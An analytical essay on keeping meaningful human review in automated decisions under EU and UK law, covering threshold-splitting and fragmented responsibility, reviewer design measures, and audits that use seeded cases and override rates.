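A rule that adds up small changes needs a starting point and a period. Suppose a law requires human review once software has cut someone's hours by 10%. If the employer compares each month only with the previous one, monthly cuts of 3% never trigger a review. If it compares each month with the worker's original hours, the fourth cut triggers one, because she has then lost 11.5%. Measuring the loss over only three months would not trigger a review, because three cuts total 8.7%.

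A period of twelve months would catch them, but an employer could respond by cutting hours more slowly. Cuts of 0.8% a month stay below 10% in any twelve-month period and still remove a quarter of someone's hours in three years. To prevent this, the law could also require a review whenever hours fall a set amount below the level a person last reviewed.

The rule should measure the net change in hours. If the software cuts a worker's hours by 3% ten times and raises them by 3% ten times, the cuts add up to 30%, but she ends with about 99% of her original hours.

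Providers could also avoid a rule by splitting a large software change into small ones. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses until 2 December 2027. The rules will apply to systems already on the market before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider could rebuild an old hiring tool through ten updates and argue that none of them was significant.

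### Several approvals and nobody who decides

Splitting by responsibility produces what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that when many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard to identify who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the idea to computer systems, to which many people and organisations also contribute.

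Suppose a benefits office divides each case among four officers. One confirms who lives in the claimant's household, another confirms the household's income, a third checks the software's calculation and the fourth approves the letter that ends the benefit. The first officer records that the claimant's partner moved out in March. The second confirms the household's income for February, which includes the partner's wages. Both entries are accurate, the arithmetic is right and the letter matches the result. The claimant loses her benefit because none of the four had to compare the dates.

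Four signatures can make such a process look safer than a decision by one officer. If four people each read the whole file and independently caught half of all errors, only about 6% would get through. But if each person read a different quarter of the file and caught half the errors in it, 50% would get through. They might also miss every error that can be found only by comparing two parts of the file.

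The office could claim that its four officers together meet the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement, because one knows the facts, another understands the calculation and a third can stop the letter. But the criteria would protect the claimant only if at least one person met all of them for the whole case. The others could still check the parts they know best.

Companies can divide responsibility in the same way. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe applications that depend on data, models and cloud services from several firms, each of which controls only part of the result. They call the limit of how far a firm can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A credit agency and a bank form a short chain of this kind.

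If the employer buys each of its four hiring modules from a different supplier, more companies are involved in the decision. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Each supplier could therefore say that it never intended its module to be combined with the others to help select candidates.

The European Commission limits that defence. A supplier cannot rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service if its marketing or examples promote a high-risk use. An organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose also takes on a provider's obligations. The employer that connects the modules could therefore become responsible for designing the combined system so that people can oversee it.

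The employer may lack the information to do this. A module's original supplier normally has to give the new provider documentation, technical access and details of known limitations, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. The supplier of the extraction module could therefore avoid the duty with a clear statement in its contract, leaving the employer responsible for a module it could not properly examine. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for suppliers that breach the duty to cooperate, but these do not help if the supplier has excluded the duty this way. Before connecting the modules, an employer in this position would do better to choose a supplier that agrees to cooperate.

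### How other fields prevent splitting

Lawmakers in other fields have long faced people who divide something to stay below a threshold. EU procurement rules, for example, require public authorities to open contracts above certain values to competition across the Union. If the threshold were €200,000, a town that needed €600,000 of cleaning could try to avoid this requirement by awarding four contracts of €150,000.

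The EU's 2014 procurement directive forbids authorities from choosing how to value a purchase in order to avoid its rules. It also forbids them from splitting a purchase if the effect is to avoid the rules, unless they have objective reasons. For regular purchases, an authority generally has to add up successive contracts of the same type over twelve months. The EU's Court of Justice decides whether contracts belong together by asking whether they serve a single economic and technical function. It applied this test in 2012 when it ruled against Germany because the municipality of Niedernhausen had split up the architects' services for renovating a community hall.

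US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. They must also treat several transactions on the same day as one if they know the transactions are by or for the same person. A customer could still avoid the report by depositing $9,500 on each of four days. Federal law therefore makes it a crime, called structuring, to divide transactions to evade the report, even if the money comes from a legal source.

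Prosecutors have to prove that purpose, which can be difficult. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required them to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year.

EU law requires an assessment of projects likely to significantly affect the environment. Ireland had required one for peat extraction only when it covered more than 50 hectares. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, partly because its thresholds did not prevent developers from avoiding an assessment by splitting projects. No peat project had undergone an assessment, although extraction had intensified and the country was losing valuable bogs. Several developers could cause such damage without planning to evade the rules, if each independently extracted peat from 40 hectares of the same bog.

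### Applying these methods to automated decisions

These laws counter splitting in three main ways. They test whether the parts share a common purpose, add the parts together over time, and ban intentional splitting. The Commission's draft describes a partial version of each method for AI systems, but does not present them as borrowed from these fields. The comparison that follows is therefore an analogy and does not describe how the law treats automated decisions today.

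The Commission's test groups modules by their combined purpose, much as the CJEU's test groups public contracts by their common function. Procurement law also has a useful requirement that an authority have an objective reason for dividing a purchase. A similar rule for hiring software would require the employer to explain why its extraction and matching modules should count separately.

The Commission comes closest to considering the combined effect of decisions over time when it discusses platform work. It says that long or frequent suspensions of a worker's account may have effects similar to permanently closing it, so several short suspensions could matter together even if none would alone. It has not proposed a comparable rule for gradual cuts to hours or pay. Legislators could create one by combining the twelve-month total used in procurement law with a fixed starting point.

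Authorities can fine providers that misclassify a system to circumvent the AI Act. This power resembles the ban on structuring and has the same weakness, because the authority has to show why the provider misclassified the system. A provider can usually give a plausible technical reason for building separate modules. Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by making human review depend on the modules' combined effect and reserving the heaviest fines for deliberate evasion. A rejected candidate could then obtain a review without having to prove anything about the employer's motives.

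These methods are less useful against splitting by responsibility. A regulator can count four partial approvals as one decision, but this does not mean anyone considered the whole case.

### Whether grouping steps is arbitrary

Businesses can object that almost any two steps in an organisation are connected in some way. A hiring process could begin with the job advertisement or with the budget that created the post, and end with the offer or after a probation period. If a regulator grouped everything in between, email software and shared calendars could become parts of a high-risk system. The supplier of a cheap scheduling tool might then face the same duties as the maker of ranking software. If the regulator grouped only some of the steps, employers might be unable to predict which ones. The Commission's draft is open to this complaint because "genuinely separable" and "materially influence"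 both leave a lot to judgement.

Regulators in other fields have developed workable tests for the same problem. US highway agencies have long asked whether a section of road has "independent utility", meaning it would be worth building even if nobody built the next section. Regulators could apply a similar test to software by asking whether an organisation would still have a use for a module without the rest of the process. A shared calendar would pass because staff use it for all kinds of meetings, but the matching module would fail because its scores are only useful for choosing candidates.

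This test would not be enough for the extraction module, which an employer might also use to keep tidy records. A regulator could then ask whether errors in the module's output would change who gets an interview. They would if the matching module relied on that output, but not if the recruiter read the original CVs and used the database only to find phone numbers.

A legislator could also divide the duties between the employer and its suppliers, as it could between a bank and a credit agency. The employer designed the process, so it could be responsible for human review of the whole, while the supplier of the scheduling tool might only have to state how the tool orders candidates. This would address much of the complaint about cost, although the AI Act does not divide its duties in quite this way.

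A test based on effects will sometimes group steps that an organisation separated for innocent reasons. A shop may cut its workers' hours every January because it has fewer customers, and restore them in spring. Under a 10% rule, these cuts could trigger a review even though the employer was not trying to avoid one. The reviewer could check the sales figures and confirm the cuts fairly quickly. Grouping would be much harder to defend if it led directly to a penalty. This is why the purpose requirement matters in the law on structuring, since a shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 at a time because her insurance does not cover more cash on the premises.

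Some cases will remain borderline, such as the recruiter who searches a database of extracted CVs. But a regulator that refuses to group any steps still relies on the boundaries the organisation chose when it designed the process. If an employer could gain an exemption by buying four modules instead of one program, it would have a reason to split the process for that purpose.

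## Design measures that keep a person's judgement in the decision

A regulator can count several modules or approvals as one decision, but someone still has to judge the whole case, with enough time and information to do it well. Organisations can arrange this in how they design their software and the reviewer's job.

### A check at the point of effect

Every decision has a point at which it affects the person, such as when a refusal letter goes out, a payment stops or an account closes. An organisation can build its software to block this step until an authorised person has recorded a decision with reasons.

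The check works however many suppliers or modules contributed to the case, so it guards against delegation and fragmentation as well as review that comes too late. In Australia's welfare system, a check on the payment itself would have meant that recording a missed appointment only opened a case, and an officer would have had to decide whether to cancel the payment. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is a legal check of this kind.

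The check has to cover every route to the outcome. A benefits office might be able to stop a payment from its own case screen, through an overnight batch, through a contractor's fraud tool or under an emergency procedure. If developers put the check in the case screen, it won't cover the other three routes. The check belongs in the payment system, which all four routes must use. Before launch, engineers can try to stop a test payment by each route without a recorded decision. In an emergency, an officer on call can record a short reason within minutes. If that is too slow, the software can place a hold that expires automatically, and any longer stop needs the usual recorded decision.

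Some harmful outcomes involve no letter or payment. A claim can sit in a queue for months, and a job applicant below a cut-off may never hear back. The organisation has to define these as outcomes too, for instance by recording a rejection for everyone it did not invite to interview when a vacancy closes. An employer whose software filtered out 9,000 applicants would then have to record 9,000 decisions, and either pay someone to read the applications or admit that software had rejected the applicants.

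The check ensures that a named person acts before the outcome takes effect, but not that she thinks about the case. Cigna's doctors already had to submit each batch of refusals, so a check they could pass with a click would have changed nothing. Requiring reasons would have slowed them down, but they could have pasted in a standard sentence within a second.

### What a reviewer needs

Organisations often expect too much of the person they assign to oversee automated decisions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) describes twelve mistaken assumptions. Two concern the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. A program that checks benefit claims may calculate an answer from contradictory income records unless its designers programmed it to refer such claims to a person.

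Organisations also make assumptions about how people and systems work together. They assume that a recommendation does not influence the reviewer, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, and that reviewers have the authority and tools to depart from the output. They also assume that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to notice the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

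The remaining three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and want to do it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), software compared tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Staff were supposed to validate the debt notices, but their targets were based on the number of notices, and many processed them without proper review.

To counter these assumptions, the EDPS recommends stable working conditions, enough time, expertise in the subject and training that includes examples of the system failing. It also recommends clear interfaces that don't overload the reviewer, and suggests confidence scores and models that people can understand. When something goes wrong, it advises the organisation to investigate its procedures and not just blame the person who signed. The report does not interpret the law, so ignoring its advice does not in itself break a rule.

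Much of the report builds on four conditions from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she has all four:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of her situation, including which action would avert the harm;
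- self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do what the role is for.

The conditions help diagnose what went wrong in a particular case. Australia's welfare officers had legal discretion but no way to exercise it in their software, so they lacked causal power. Mr Celantano, the tax officer in *Pintarich*, could have cancelled all the interest but did not know he could, so he lacked epistemic access. A reviewer who has watched an uneventful screen for six hours may lose self-control in this sense, because her attention wanders even when she means to concentrate.

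Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An employer who withholds any of them therefore cannot fairly blame the reviewer for what she failed to prevent. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. This makes the conditions adaptable, but an office cannot derive a maximum caseload from them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which is based on workshops, partly fills this gap by combining the conditions with principles from work psychology and giving interface designers concrete guidance.

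### Forming a view before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who sees "high risk" at the top of the screen tends to notice whatever in the file supports it. To prevent this, the software can withhold its recommendation until she has read the file and entered a provisional decision. She then sees the recommendation and keeps or changes her decision. This counters proxy signals because the record contains a judgement that the recommendation could not have influenced.

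The evidence is encouraging but not strong. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case before they decide seems to partly counter the effect, although people then like the system less. Green, who doubts most forms of human oversight, accepts that a preliminary decision can improve how people use an algorithm. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which AI advice sharply reduced people's willingness to withhold judgement, whatever the stakes. A reviewer who has not yet seen a recommendation may therefore be more willing to say that a file lacks the information she needs, provided the form lets her enter "cannot decide yet" and request that information.

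An independent first view helps most when the organisation also plans what happens after a disagreement. Suppose an officer working alone decides 80 of 100 cases correctly, the software gets 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 74 cases, of which only two are wrong. In the other 26, the software is right 18 times and the officer eight times. If the officer always has the last word and never changes her mind, the office gets 80 cases right, the same as without the software. If a colleague reviews the 26 disagreements afresh and decides 22 of them correctly, the office gets 94 right.

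The EDPS distinguishes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check a decision. They can work in sequence, with the second confirming or challenging the first, or in parallel, with neither knowing the other's answer. Parallel review costs more, but it keeps one person's view from influencing the other's.

The main drawback of having reviewers enter a decision before they see the software's recommendation is the extra time. If reading a file unaided takes ten minutes and checking a recommendation takes four, an office with 300 cases a week needs 50 hours instead of 20. The software then improves decisions but saves little work, and the office may have bought it to save work. Reviewers under pressure can also enter "refuse" for every case and change it once the recommendation appears. If the software sorts the queue by risk, they can guess the recommendation from a file's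 position before they decide.

### Equal effort to accept and reject

Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report each time they override an output may let it stand if they doubt they can justify changing it. UK Home Office officials face a similar requirement to explain their overrides.

Requiring people to correct the errors they report does not necessarily lower their overall accuracy. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Those who had to make corrections missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' other characteristics.

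Extra work for rejecting a figure therefore changed which mistakes people made but not how many. This still matters when the mistakes harm different people. If software recommends refusing a benefit, a claimant loses her income when staff miss an error, and the office loses money when staff wrongly overrule the software. An office that makes it harder to reject the recommendation is choosing to miss more errors in exchange for fewer wrong corrections.

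One way to equalise the effort is to require reasons for both answers. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested this in a university data science course (*Think Before You Accept*, 2026). Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from a language model, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited invented references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. Sixty-five students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

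Requiring students to give reasons made them more selective. Those who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance.

It also took time. Among students who did not accept all eight suggestions, the median time rose from about 121 to 297 seconds, or 22 seconds more per suggestion. That would add almost two and a half hours to the day of an officer with 400 files. Many of the reasons were superficial, such as "it's reasonable", and some students gave "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. The students did the exercise only once, and half of the suggestions they saw were flawed. Officers who meet one error in a hundred files, month after month, may well write emptier reasons, or have another program write them.

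A better form might ask for a fact from the file to support the decision, such as the date of a payslip. This is a guess, since Tao and colleagues did not test it, but a co-worker could at least check the fact.

Agreeing with the software and overriding it can take equal effort even if only harmful outcomes require full reasons when they take effect. This works if the amount of work depends on the outcome and not on whether the reviewer agrees with the software. Every refusal would need full reasons, even when the software recommended it, and every approval would need the same short note, whatever the software recommended.

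### Files, caseloads and targets

A reviewer who sees only a score has nothing to check it against. She needs to see the applicant's documents and explanation on the screen by default, and to have a way to ask for more. This is especially useful when scoring is delegated to another company, which often sends the score without the facts behind it.

Access alone does not let people catch every kind of error. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of misspelt or misread figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, which they could find by looking at the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. A benefits officer with the payslips in front of her may notice a wrong wage but not an outdated rule. The screen can show the current rule next to the fact it applies to, but this helps only if someone independent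 of the software keeps the rule up to date.

Caseload limits help prevent gradual bypass. An office can time careful reviews of ordinary cases and calculate how many reviewers it needs. If 1,200 cases arrive each week and a review takes 12 minutes, the reviews take 240 hours, which requires eight people who each have 30 hours a week to read files. Five reviewers could handle only 750 cases at that pace, and without a limit they would probably read faster to get through the rest. A limit built into the software would leave the remaining 450 cases waiting, so managers would notice the shortage at once.

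Waiting also harms people, so a limit needs a rule for handling the backlog. A benefits office could keep paying existing claimants until someone reviews their case, which would give it a financial reason to hire more reviewers. The delay would still harm new applicants. Spending more time on a case also doesn't guarantee a careful review. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy, although slower participants were more accurate after the researchers controlled for other factors.

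Reviewers also need protection from targets that reward them for agreeing with the system. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An organisation can leave agreement rates and files per day out of appraisals, and put reviewers under a manager who is not responsible for output. Otherwise, reviewers can face the conflict Sterz and colleagues describe, in which a recruiter must both find the best candidates and correct unfair rankings.

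Removing the written target may not be enough, because reviewers can still act on what they know their employer wants. The EDPS summarises a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals, on discrimination in hiring and lending. Some participants saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some from a system that was not, and others saw none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they put their employer's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implicit.

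Requiring reviewers to make a minimum number of overrides would be a poor solution. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested how concern for one's image affects the use of AI advice. Participants in the treatment group followed the advice 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew it was 85% accurate, but the answers they replaced it with were right only about 25% of the time. Their performance fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2%. Reviewers who must disagree to prove their independence may also replace sound recommendations with worse decisions in applicants' cases.

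### Proving the human role before deployment

Any of these measures can fail in a particular office, and if the organisation finds out only after launch, it has already harmed people. Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", which would require a government agency to justify both the algorithm and the human role before using either.

The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the software is, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests, software can decide mostly or entirely alone. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people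 should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

If people and software are to work together, the report must include evidence that they can. Green suggests testing the arrangement first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. The agency must also plan how it will monitor the arrangement after launch. It then publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had such a procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on the technology's proposed uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report in public before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the US procedure for new regulations,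 in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments.

This differs from the data protection impact assessments that Lazcoz and de Hert want controllers to use for the same purpose. Controllers write these assessments themselves, and the GDPR does not require them to publish the results, so a weak argument for a reviewer's role may go unchallenged. The EDPS also calls for institutional review before deployment, such as public evaluation and approval. It draws on the legal scholar Johann Laux, who wants oversight to be designed on the assumption that people can be biased or mistaken. His proposals include written justifications, limited terms for supervisors, decisions by more than one person and a right to challenge the result in court.

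Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments as ways to test human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that a stop button exists and that the reviewer has heard of automation bias. This is cheap, but a process can pass even if it catches no errors. An experiment can show whether reviewers notice bad outputs, but it is expensive and needs specialists, its results may not hold in another office, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after updates or changes of staff. They suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer.

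That seems sensible for small organisations, but a benefits agency that decides 100,000 cases a year has the resources to test 50 officers on old cases first. The test will probably make the process look better than it is, since officers are more alert when they know someone is watching. Failure is therefore more informative than success. Public approval also has limits, since a council can misunderstand the evidence or approve a harsh system because its voters dislike the people affected. Green's proposal covers only government, so a regulator would have to take the council's place for a bank.

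### Admitting that software decides

An organisation could instead drop the reviewer, state openly that software decides, and spend the money on testing the software and hearing appeals. The EDPS takes a similar but more limited position. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants deployers to presume that the system operates autonomously and to oversee it effectively.

People in the EU can have more rights when a company admits that a decision was automated, because a company that claims a human made the decision can deny owing them a review. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the person affected may not know about the reviewer whose involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and has no specific right to be told.

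Whether appeals correct more mistakes than a review of every refusal depends on how many wrongly refused applicants appeal. Suppose software refuses 10,000 applications a month, 500 of them wrongly, and the organisation can pay for 500 hours of human work. Reviewers could spend three minutes on every refusal, which might correct 50 mistakes, or 30 minutes on each of up to 1,000 appeals. If a fifth of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and reviewers get 80% of their cases right, appeals correct 80 mistakes. If only one in 50 appeals, they correct eight. Better testing that lowered the error rate among refusals from 5% to 4% would prevent 100 mistakes without anyone having to appeal.

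These figures support full automation for decisions that apply a fixed rule to reliable facts, where testing can find most mistakes and a reviewer adds little. They don't support it where the law requires someone to consider personal circumstances, because testing can't replace that person's judgement. A company also has to provide the safeguards it promises. Lazcoz and de Hert report that Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because the company had automated decisions about its riders under the contract exception without the required measures.

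A legislator could require organisations that claim a human decides to show, with test results, that their reviewers can change outcomes for good reason. Organisations that do not make this claim would have to accept all the duties that apply to automated decisions. Appointing a reviewer in name only would then bring no legal advantage.

### Discretion that adds error or bias

Reviewers with more freedom may use it badly. Green cites substantial evidence that people's overrides of algorithms tend to make decisions worse, and several studies in which judges overrode risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways. A prejudiced admissions officer with time, knowledge and authority can do more harm than one who just confirms the ranking.

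Human judgement can make a decision worse when the decision is only a prediction. If a lender only wants to know who will repay, and its software predicts this better than its officers do, officers who change the result on instinct will make it less accurate. But many legal decisions involve more than a prediction. An official deciding whether to cancel a benefit may have to weigh a missed appointment against an illness, and an accurate prediction of future absences does not settle how much the illness should count.

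In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing and relied on their discretion to correct its errors. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He thinks the court should have examined the score's quality, and whether an algorithm should influence a sentence at all, before relying on judges to correct its errors.

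Where discretion is necessary, an organisation can limit the harm it does. It can let reviewers depart from a recommendation only for reasons connected with the purpose of the decision, and have disputed cases decided by a colleague who has seen neither the software's answer nor the reviewer's. Some organisations might let a reviewer override alone only in the applicant's favour. This prevents one officer from adding a refusal, but leniency can discriminate too. If software recommends refusing 500 people in each of two groups with similar cases, and officers approve 50 from one group and 25 from the other, the second group has been treated worse even though every override helped someone. The organisation would notice only if it recorded overrides by group, as Green recommends for racial disparities. Comparing groups also allowed researchers to see that Allegheny County's workers had narrowed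 the algorithm's racial gap.

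## Audits that test whether review changes outcomes

An organisation can give its reviewers time, authority and a well-designed screen and still not know whether they correct any errors. Asking the organisation is a poor way to find out. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. Employers in the ICO's recruitment study gave similar assurances, and many of those assurances were probably wrong. An auditor therefore has to measure how often reviewers change an outcome that should change.

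### Tracing outcomes back from the people affected

An auditor who starts from the organisation's own list of automated decision systems will miss any system left off it. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their software as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". It takes this to mean that many systems retain some human involvement, but the label alone does not prove that they do.

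It is safer for an auditor to sample from everyone who received an adverse outcome than from the review team's files, which contain only the cases that reached a reviewer. At a benefits office, she can take a random sample of stopped payments. At an employer, she can start with everyone who applied and remove those who got the job. She may also need to sample more heavily from small groups. If a group makes up 5% of claimants, a random sample of 200 will include about ten of its members. Even if the software wrongly refused one in eight of them, she would expect to see about one error, too few to notice a pattern.

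For each person in the sample, the auditor works backwards from the letter or the stopped payment through every approval, score, rule and data source, noting when each step happened and which organisation carried it out. Contracts don't reliably show who did what. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, audited providers of recruitment software and found that several wrongly described themselves as processors, which handle data only on a controller's behalf (*AI in recruitment outcomes report*). Some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters, usually through vague contracts. Timestamps are harder to dispute. If a score arrived at 2:10 a.m. and the rejection email went out at 2:11, nobody at the employer considered the application.

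This tracing depends on good records. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log what reviewers decided, including any challenge to the system and the considerations behind the final decision. Software logging has no settled standard yet, so an auditor who traces a decision through three suppliers may have to match their records by hand. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI system logging had reached its last draft and that its European counterpart was at an earlier stage.

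Next, the auditor marks each point at which a person could have changed the outcome before it took effect. A job description doesn't prove that an officer had this power, so she should ask one to enter a different answer in a test case and see whether the software accepts it. Australia's welfare system would have failed this test. If she finds no such point, software decided the case and she has nothing further to test. Otherwise, she still has to check whether reviewers use the power they have.

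### Four measures and what each one misses

An auditor can calculate four figures for a team of reviewers:

- Review coverage = adverse outcomes that a person reviewed before they took effect ÷ all adverse outcomes
- Override rate = recommendations that reviewers changed ÷ recommendations that they reviewed
- Correction rate = seeded cases that reviewers corrected ÷ seeded cases that reached them
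- Time ratio = time spent on a case ÷ time needed to read the file

A seeded case is a test case with a recommendation known to be wrong. The auditor places it among real cases to see whether reviewers catch the error.

Auditors can detect sequencing from low review coverage. A recruiter who reads only a shortlist may have reviewed 9% of the employer's rejections, however carefully she reads. Auditors can also use coverage to detect fragmentation, as long as they count everyone who lost out and not just the people whose cases a module recorded as decisions. But an insurer would have perfect coverage even if its doctors signed refusals in batches without opening a file.

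The override rate is the easiest figure to obtain. A rate of zero over thousands of cases suggests that review has been delegated to people who cannot change the output, because they lack the authority or their software does not accept changes. Most real rates are harder to interpret. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may trust a good tool, but such high agreement also raises doubts about whether they judge for themselves.

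The correction rate is the most direct test of proxy signals, because a signature on a wrong recommendation counts as a failure. It works for delegated reviews too, since the auditor can send the same cases to a contractor or a checking program. It does not cover people whose cases never reach a reviewer, or kinds of error that the auditor did not seed.

A low time ratio shows that a workload makes reading impossible. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the example of a reviewer who must decide on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. She would have to read about 21 pages a minute in an eight-hour day. At one minute a page, she would need 10,000 minutes but have only 480, a time ratio of about 0.05. A ratio of 1 or more is little evidence that a reviewer read the files, since she may open a file without reading it.

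### How to build a seeded case

The auditor needs cases whose correct outcome is known. She can use closed files that a tribunal has settled, or have several experienced officers decide a file independently and keep it only if they agree. She then removes the claimant's identity and either attaches a wrong recommendation or plants an error in the data that leads the software to produce one. The case enters the ordinary queue, and the software prevents any decision on it from taking effect.

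The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught misspellings far more often than misapplied rules, so an auditor who planted only misspellings would have overestimated their ability to catch errors. Auditors should plant several kinds of error and report a separate detection rate for each.

The auditor also needs control cases, which come from the same kind of file but carry a correct recommendation. Without them, a reviewer could score well by rejecting recommendations indiscriminately. A reviewer who changes half of all recommendations at random will correct about 50 of 100 cases seeded with a wrong recommendation, but will also introduce errors into about half of the control cases.

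Airport security already uses a version of this method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats, such as an image of a weapon, into luggage X-rays at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn at once whether they found or missed the item. The EDPS recommends the technique mainly to keep people alert when real failures are rare, but the records of found and missed items also give a correction rate. The ICO's optional measures include similar "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to test whether the human reviewer disagrees.

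### A worked audit

Software at a hypothetical benefits office recommends stopping 5,000 people's benefits over three months. The reviewers approve 98% of these recommendations and change the other 100. The office's manager can't tell from these figures whether the software was wrong in exactly 100 cases and the reviewers found them all, or whether the reviewers approved almost everything unread.

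The reason is that the override rate mixes three unknown quantities:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers change, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that they change. Auditors cannot tell from override data alone what share of errors reviewers catch. An override rate of 2% could come from a system that errs in 2% of cases and reviewers who catch every error, or from a system that errs in 10% of cases and reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors. In the second case, 400 people wrongly lose their benefits.

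The auditor therefore adds 100 seeded cases to the queue. The reviewers correct 12 of them. Because 100 cases are only a sample, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20% (a 95% confidence interval). To estimate how often the software is wrong, she asks experienced officers to decide 400 of the real cases without seeing the software's recommendations. They disagree with the software in 16 of them, or 4%.

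If 4% of the 5,000 recommendations are wrong, there are 200 errors. At a correction rate of 12%, reviewers correct about 24 and let about 176 through. Uncertainty about the correction rate means that between 160 and 186 errors could get through. Uncertainty about the error rate matters more, because finding 16 errors in 400 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5% to 6.4%. With the correction rate held at 12%, roughly 110 to 280 errors could get through. An auditor who wants a more precise total should therefore redecide more real cases before seeding more false ones.

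Reviewers may be better at spotting real errors than planted ones. Even so, 100 overrides can correct at most 100 errors, so if the software made 200, at least 100 people wrongly lost their benefits.

If only 24 of the 100 overrides corrected an error, the other 76 changed a recommendation that was right. The office would then have 252 wrong outcomes, compared with 200 if it had no reviewers. Claimants would still be slightly better off, because 176 of them would wrongly lose their benefits instead of 200, but the other 76 overrides would cost the office money. The auditor should read those 76 files before calling the overrides mistakes, since the officers may have had discretion to make an exception.

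According to payment records, 6,125 people lost their benefits in those three months. Reviewers approved only 4,900 of these decisions, so review coverage is 80%. An overnight program stopped the other 1,225 payments without review. If 4% of those decisions were also wrong, another 49 people lost their benefits by mistake, and no seeded case could have revealed these errors. Reviewers spend a median of three minutes on a file that takes 12 minutes to read carefully. This time ratio of 0.25 suggests that the office has too few reviewers and that more training would not help much.

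An audit of this kind estimates how many people the office has wronged but does not identify most of them. To find them, someone would have to reread the 4,900 approved files, which would take 980 hours at 12 minutes each. The office could begin with the kinds of case in which reviewers missed the most seeded errors. The ICO expects organisations to have a process for reviewing decisions again or overturning them, and mentions the case of one rogue reviewer. Here the whole team missed errors, so people from outside it should do the rereading.

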